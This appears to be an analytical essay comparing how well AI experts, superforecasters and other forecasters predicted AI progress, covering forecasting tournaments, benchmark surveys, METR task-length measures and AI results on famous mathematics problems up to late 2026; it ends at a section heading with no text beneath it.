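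The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. The participants worked through four stages over about four months. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone and then joined online groups of their own type. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again.

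The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. That method can't work for forecasts about 2100, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also rewarded good written arguments.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants who commented there said that reading hasty notes from anonymous teammates took a lot of time and that replies often came more than a week later.

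### Who counted as an AI expert

On questions about AI, the tournament counted only its AI experts as "domain experts". Two analysts had sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts typically worked on the risks in question at universities, laboratories or think tanks, so an AI expert might study the dangers of AI instead of building it. The group therefore only partly overlaps with AI specialists. About 42% of all the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI. People with that worry may already have expected fast progress.

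The group was also small. Only five AI experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by a given year, and nine forecast the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a demanding set of tests. Hadshar reports another example of how much a small sample can matter. The five AI experts who answered in the tournament gave a median 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When a survey after the tournament asked 23 AI experts the same question, their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median rose only from 2.75% to 3%, although more than twice as many answered the second time.

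The later survey offered no reward for accuracy, which may explain part of the drop among the experts. But the few experts who chose to answer during the tournament probably also expected much more from AI than the rest did. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, two or three people could have changed the experts' figures substantially.

### What the two groups expected of AI

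By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages) and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best secondary-school students). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to each outcome. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

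| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups therefore expected AI progress to come later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If each outcome counts as an event that happened, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

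One reason for the gap may be that the AI experts knew about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be at most 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, and Steinhardt thinks most of the superforecasters had not considered this result. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher from the start. The superforecasters later raised theirs, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Even then, the 95th percentile of their forecasts was lower than the AI experts'.

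Some people knew far more than either group. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest wrote that he skipped the MMLU questions because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Other insiders may have done the same for good reasons, such as confidentiality agreements. Tournaments like these can therefore lack forecasts from the best-informed specialists on the questions where their knowledge would matter most.

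### The Olympiad forecast

The Olympiad question had the most surprising result. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the AI experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both groups did very badly by this measure, and their scores were close, because both forecasts were more than 90 percentage points below 100%.

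Another way to compare the two forecasts is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other group gave. Here it is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, which raises the experts' chance of being right from 50% to about 79%.

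Neither outcome could have given equally strong evidence for the superforecasters. If AI had not won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 97.7 / 91.4, or about 1.07 in their favour, which is hardly any evidence. When two groups both think an event unlikely, the outcome can strongly favour one group's forecast only if the event happens.

### Why four questions are weak evidence

The four AI questions were not independent, because all four tested how well language models handle text and mathematics, and the same advances improved the results on all of them. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the record on MATH. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the AI experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence that they were the better guide.

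If a single cause had decided all four outcomes, they would count as one surprise, and the ratio would be the Olympiad question's 3.7 instead of 65. The correct ratio is somewhere between the two, probably much closer to 3.7.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. In 2022 the most popular ones tested language models, which then improved very quickly. On a benchmark of altered images in Steinhardt's first contest, progress was slower than forecast. If a tournament had asked four questions about that kind of test, or about robots folding laundry, the more cautious group might have looked better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and four related questions add few independent results.

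The superforecasters nonetheless did worse than the specialists on every one of these questions. This casts doubt on the popular view that specialists were slow to see AI progress because they were too close to it, while skilled outsiders saw it clearly. If that were true, the superforecasters should have done better on at least some questions.

### Accuracy on all subjects

The experts' lead over the superforecasters disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The most accurate group in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, about 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them near the 3rd percentile, so knowledge or forecasting skill clearly helped.

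Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The climate experts were further off than the superforecasters on both climate questions because they expected more change, which is also why the AI experts were closer on AI. The two groups of experts were different people, so one group's temperament cannot explain both results. In both fields, optimists about the field may be more likely to enter it, and such experts will look well informed when their field speeds up and naive when it stalls. Six questions are too few to separate this effect from real knowledge of AI, but they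 are a reason not to attribute all of the AI experts' lead to insight.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH, where the best score was already rising fast, so this result reflects the mix of questions more than it reflects AI.

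### The gain from pooling forecasts

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. This gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so asking many people from either group would have helped much more than choosing the better group. Even so, the median forecasts only weakly outperformed assuming that nothing would change, and they did not outperform assuming that the trend would continue.

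As with Tetlock's hedgehogs, the gain from taking the median depends on forecasters making errors in opposite directions. If five forecasters give an event chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.33, while their median of 50% scores 0.25. If they are all too low, at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, their scores average 0.65 and the median of 20% scores 0.64, almost no better.

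Most specialists and superforecasters put too little probability on rapid AI progress, so adding more of them would have made the forecast steadier, but it would still have been too late.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The two groups disagreed most about the long run. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The gap was widest on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

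The AI experts' forecasts moved further apart despite discussion. Over the tournament, the spread of their median dates for advanced AI grew by 35%, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%. On whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the experts' spread roughly tripled. Five to nine experts answered, so one person changing their mind could account for much of this.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it has not. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved up to 2025 with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. People who were best at predicting other participants' answers did give lower estimates of risk, but that skill may only show that they understood what most people believed.

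This is a weak test, because most of the early questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants' scores were very similar. The AI experts' better record on four benchmarks does not show that they are right about the dangers of AI, nor does the superforecasters' record on politics show that the experts are wrong.

The groups' forecasts also differed on AI milestones that have not resolved. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI that could pass the set of tests was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he does not.

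## How forecasts made since late 2024 are turning out

In the 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in language models. Later forecasters knew about such misses and could adjust for them, perhaps too much. Two newer projects show how these forecasters did. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked its followers to forecast a list of measures for the end of 2025. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

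### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four in five of those had five years or less, so only about 60 respondents had more. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, while the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave it an even chance by 2047. The respondents are therefore a poor sample of specialists, but their answers show how well people who expect unusually fast progress can forecast the next year.

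The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the gain they expected as a percentage of the actual gain, so a figure below 100% means they underestimated the gain.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
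| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1, and respondents correctly expected AI to score above 1 within the year. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-Bench Verified.

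Of the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some judged the tasks hard and did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, so their mistake was about companies rather than AI. On OSWorld, cautious respondents argued that the tasks needed skill with images, which language models lacked. A system can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen, but few people knew that at the time. The organisers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result partly concern different tests.

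The best SWE-Bench score reached only about 81%, although people had given good reasons for forecasting a higher one. Companies were working hard on that benchmark, and scores on other benchmarks had usually climbed quickly to the ceiling once they passed the halfway point. Epoch AI has no firm explanation for the shortfall. Of the benchmark's problems, 87% had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, so no single model could yet solve every problem that some model had solved.

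### FrontierMath and the effect of one release

FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a number or a matrix. About a quarter are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The best score was 2% when Epoch AI released the benchmark in late 2024. Within a month, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%, but the model scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's later tests.

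The o3 announcement came while AI Digest's survey was open. The median forecast before it was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. The overall median of 40% was accurate, but it combined forecasts from people who expected too little with forecasts from people who overreacted to o3. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI also overreacted, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. The analyst reasoned that a system able to do most of the graduate-level problems should score close to 75%. But the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

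### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents predicted the effects of AI less accurately than its test scores. They expected the three companies' revenue to a little more than triple, but it grew much faster. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old. If respondents had started from the corrected total of $6.4 billion and applied the growth of two to three times a year that many of them assumed, they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, nearly five times the corrected total.

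Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives these medians a Brier score of 0.26, about the same score as answering 50% every time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to a person with only basic training in biology. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

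### Whether early dates for HLMI went with better forecasts

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their mean accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for those who expected HLMI later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

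The respondents were about right on benchmarks, including those who expected HLMI after 2030, so their accuracy supports the later dates as well as it supports 2030. This is possible because people who agree about next year's scores can disagree about how much those scores reveal about general capability. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of very fast AI development, says a naive reading of the respondents' accuracy would put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

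Individual results show the same pattern. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 calculation put AGI in the 2050s, came third out of 413. Three AI Futures Project staff members, who expected it much earlier, came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, and each did worst on either SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

### Carlini's test of overconfidence

Forecasters can also misjudge how precise their forecasts are. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher known for his work on security, remarked in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that people with very confident opinions about AI would have been equally confident five years earlier. He asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true value.

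*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before any answer was known, that many forecasts by Carlini's readers were overconfident. Readers gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, and readers could answer with a range as wide as 0 to 100%. At most half of them could be right, because no single result fell within more than half of the ranges. For example, if five of ten people give ranges entirely below 80% and the other five give ranges entirely above it, at least five will be wrong. Answers to the other questions were similarly overconfident.

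He saw the fault both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful, so it is not a bias toward early or late dates.

AI Digest's respondents set better ranges than Carlini's readers. AI Digest invited them to add ranges they were 80% sure of, and between 111 and 149 people did so for each question. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% did. These respondents were forecasting one year ahead, whereas Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead. Those who added a range may also have been the more careful forecasters.

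### How the expert panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is meant to run for three years. Roughly once a month, the institute sends the same people new questions on a theme such as robotics or scientific research. Panelists forecast quantities at fixed dates, probabilities and the years in which events will happen, and they can explain their answers in writing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, whereas the 2022 tournament had as few as five AI experts on some questions.

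In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Nobody can score these answers yet, but within nine months both groups had decided that their first ones were a little low.

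Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defining it as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, superforecasters gave a date 14 years later than AI experts did.

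### Task length in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, using METR's measure of task length in hours of skilled human work. The best system at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

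On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December. The experts' median forecast would be right only if the record rose by no more than about 10% over the next eight months.

The experts had in effect predicted a doubling about every seven months, while METR had found a doubling about every four months. At METR's pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts expected even slower growth after that. Their median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2030, which implies a doubling every year and a half or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028. If the record kept doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's level, it would reach eight hours around October 2026. Simple trend extrapolation therefore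 looks set to beat both the experts and the superforecasters on this question.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the measurement. METR calculates the figure by fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the staff time to test every system. In August 2026, the page still had no result newer than Mythos Preview's, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one. Anyone forecasting the record must also guess which models METR will test.

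The lengths are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make any one length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours could be anything from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The panel's question will resolve on the figure METR publishes, so this uncertainty affects how much the forecast means but not who was closer.

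Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Someone who extrapolated from the shorter range could have forecast too much progress. The panel's question begins at 1.5 hours, beyond that range, so the problem does not excuse the panel's low forecasts.

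*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that progress is getting harder to measure. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters who expected continued gains on tasks with checkable answers were right, but the same forecast would have been too optimistic for tasks that require judgement.

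### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

The median forecast from the panel's experts was 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so reaching 75% requires gains of only about 7 percentage points a year, compared with at least about 20 points in 2025. Gains slow as scores approach a ceiling, and the research-level quarter of the problems could be much harder than the rest. But by late 2026 AI systems were proving results on open mathematical problems, so even the research-level problems are unlikely to keep scores below 75% until 2030.

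AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro soon outpaced the experts' forecast. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers. The organisers regularly replace the problems, and later sets may be harder, but the best score on record cannot fall, so the 2030 forecast can only be exactly right or too low. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030.

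The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so the new model added two to what AI had already solved. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems. They were wrong about the benchmark, but a miss of about three problems is little evidence about programming ability in general.

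As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel. These examples show that several forecasts were too low, but without those scores it is unclear which group of panelists was most accurate.

### The three-scenario question

The institute's best-known result came from a question that many people misunderstood. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the early version of the first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

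Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not the chance that each scenario would happen. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it does not, because people disagree about what they see. She should then estimate the share at 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%. A reader who mistook that share for her probability of rapid progress would think she considered it more than twice as likely as she did.

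The panelists may not have answered the question as written. The descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster said publicly that he had given his own probability by mistake. The published average probably mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them now.

After critics raised the problem in November 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say progress best matches the rapid scenario. The institute chose this unusual wording because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them, but nobody can score a private opinion about which scenario came true. Critics suggested asking experts for both the scenario's probability and the predicted vote.

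They also objected to the choices. Even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected much less could only choose "slow". One of the researchers behind the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The benchmark and task-length questions do not have these faults, because forecasters predict a number that someone else will publish.

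### Errors in both directions

The AI Digest survey is the fairest test here of whether forecasts tend to be too low or too high, because all its questions closed on the same date. The panel's questions close later. Its forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro and task length have already proved too low, but forecasts that are too high can't be identified until their questions close.

Forecasts of very fast progress can also be wrong. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario had SWE-Bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the predicted gain was about five times the actual one. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public statements about that year, found that most of them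 overestimated AI. It notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI, so the collection is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

AI progress in 2026 was faster than some careful observers had expected. In November METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's, so his forecast may prove less wrong than it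 looks next to METR's main estimate.

AI also improved at forecasting sooner than a professional forecaster had expected. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and that he doubted they were the right tool. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled humans on its forecasting benchmark, meaning that it could no longer find a statistically reliable difference. By August AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest, and de Neufville had changed his mind.

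## When the expert knows the task rather than the AI

Most of the panel's experts work on AI, economics or policy, but forecasts about AI in a particular field often come from experts in that field, such as mathematicians and virologists. An AI specialist may know how quickly scores on a mathematics benchmark have risen, but not whether the remaining problems are much like the ones AI has already solved. A mathematician can judge that easily, but may not know how fast models improve.

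Suppose a newspaper asks a mathematician when AI will prove a famous conjecture. She knows that every attempt has failed at the same place, so she thinks a proof needs a new idea. The AI systems she has tried only combine known methods, so she answers that a proof is decades away. Her view of the conjecture deserves trust, but her view of AI may already be out of date. Her answer also depends on how soon AI will be able to come up with new ideas, which her training doesn't help her predict.

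The forecast fails if a machine finds a route that people did not consider, as chess programs did with massive search, or if the missing ability arrives within a year or two. It also fails if people were stuck because of human limits. If a proof combines four branches of mathematics and each takes five years to learn, hardly anyone could find it. A system trained on the literature of all four does not face that obstacle.

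Judging a task by how hard people find it can also make forecasts too early. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and badly at things people find trivial, such as moving objects. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 made both mistakes, expecting too much of robots that fold laundry and too little of AI in the Putnam competition, so subject experts aren't the only ones who make this kind of error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he tries to avoid it by reminding himself that a problem he finds extremely hard may be fairly easy for a system with enormous computing power.

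### What leading mathematicians expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time. That stayed true for 26 years, but he gave no date, so nobody can score the remark as a forecast.

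In 2024 Epoch AI asked several leading mathematicians about the problems in FrontierMath, its new benchmark. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, thought they would be too hard for AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, said that solving even one was well beyond AI at the time. The best AI score rose from 2% to about 41% in little more than a year.

This does not quite refute the experts, because Epoch AI had shown them some of its hardest problems. Three quarters of the benchmark is at undergraduate or graduate level, so a system could reach 41% without solving anything like the problems they saw. But two years later AI systems were solving open research problems, so "several years" was probably too long even for the hardest problems.

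In December 2024 the mathematician Daniel Litt accepted an even-money bet against a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the Clay Institute's prize problems, by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he lost $200 about six weeks before the deadline. In June 2025 Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that AI was very far from being able "to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

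### The panel's forecasts for the prize problems

Two to three months after Bridson's remark, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The table gives the median expert's answers beside Mayland's. The last column is a simple base rate, calculated as if solutions will continue at their past pace of one of the seven problems in 25 years.

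| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland | One solution every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert gave AI almost exactly the chance of success implied by human mathematicians' past record. Many panelists with low forecasts cited this record and noted that some of the problems had been open for more than a century. But the record came from a period when AI could contribute nothing, so it was little help in predicting what AI would do next.

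The forecasts also varied widely around the median. According to LEAP, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less. For the chance by 2040, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%.

Panelists with low forecasts also cited the nature of the problems. One mathematician wrote that known techniques solve contest problems in an afternoon, whereas a prize problem can take a whole career. Another panelist granted that AI could get new results with known techniques, but thought that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. Several believed that solving a prize problem required new concepts, which systems of the current design could not supply. A few said that AI systems learn by trial and error from problems whose answers somebody can grade, and that it was unclear how this would take them beyond the best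 human mathematicians.

The panelists who expected more thought that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof can be checked. They expected current models to be enough when paired with tools such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

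Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored Hassabis's statement or dismissed it as company talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast, though he wondered whether Hassabis was exaggerating. AI solved the problem 20 months after Hassabis spoke, two months after his range ended, but OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, announced the solution. Hassabis had better information than most panelists, but company leaders have made many other predictions that failed.

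The panel cannot show whether knowledge of mathematics made forecasts more conservative, because few of its members are mathematicians. Experts of every category, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Outsiders who worried less about the need for new concepts did not expect a solution sooner.

### How AI reached the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the important zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero, lie on a single line. If his hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

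Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to try to prove the full hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a long-standing result on the share of zeros known to obey the rule. Its first responses were sceptical of the improvement, and the staff member had to encourage it to continue. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training text that open problems are very hard and that AI has limits. If so, it picked up from people's writing the habit of judging machines by what humans find difficult.

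In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to the problem Hassabis had apparently meant, showing that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents found the argument under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Mint reports that it took them 88 hours.

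On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians saw as a step toward the full one. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He recognised many of the ideas in the proof, which people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together, so human limits seem to have been part of the obstacle.

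Even after that result, Tao gave a distant date for the full hypothesis, though accounts of his remark differ. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he thought people and AI might manage it by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports him saying that nobody should expect it before then. Thirty-five days later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main library of mathematics, had run the code through several independent proof checkers. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that both the statement of the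 hypothesis and the proof are correct.

Tao's forecast of the date was wrong, but he seems to have been right about what the problem required. In March 2026, he said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, fits that description. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and he steered the project toward a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different ideas from the October result. Tao's forecast failed because AI could help make such a connection far sooner than he expected.

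People who lacked his knowledge of the subject also predicted a date that was too late, though they were off by less. On Metaculus, the expected date was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz notes that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

Bridson took 18 months to change his mind. In December 2026 he told the BBC that mathematics was like the canary in the coal mine, an early sign of what AI would do elsewhere. According to a summary in the Israeli newspaper Globes, he now thinks that nobody should underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability compared with people's, and that discoveries scientists had thought were decades away may come much sooner.

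### How the panel's question will resolve

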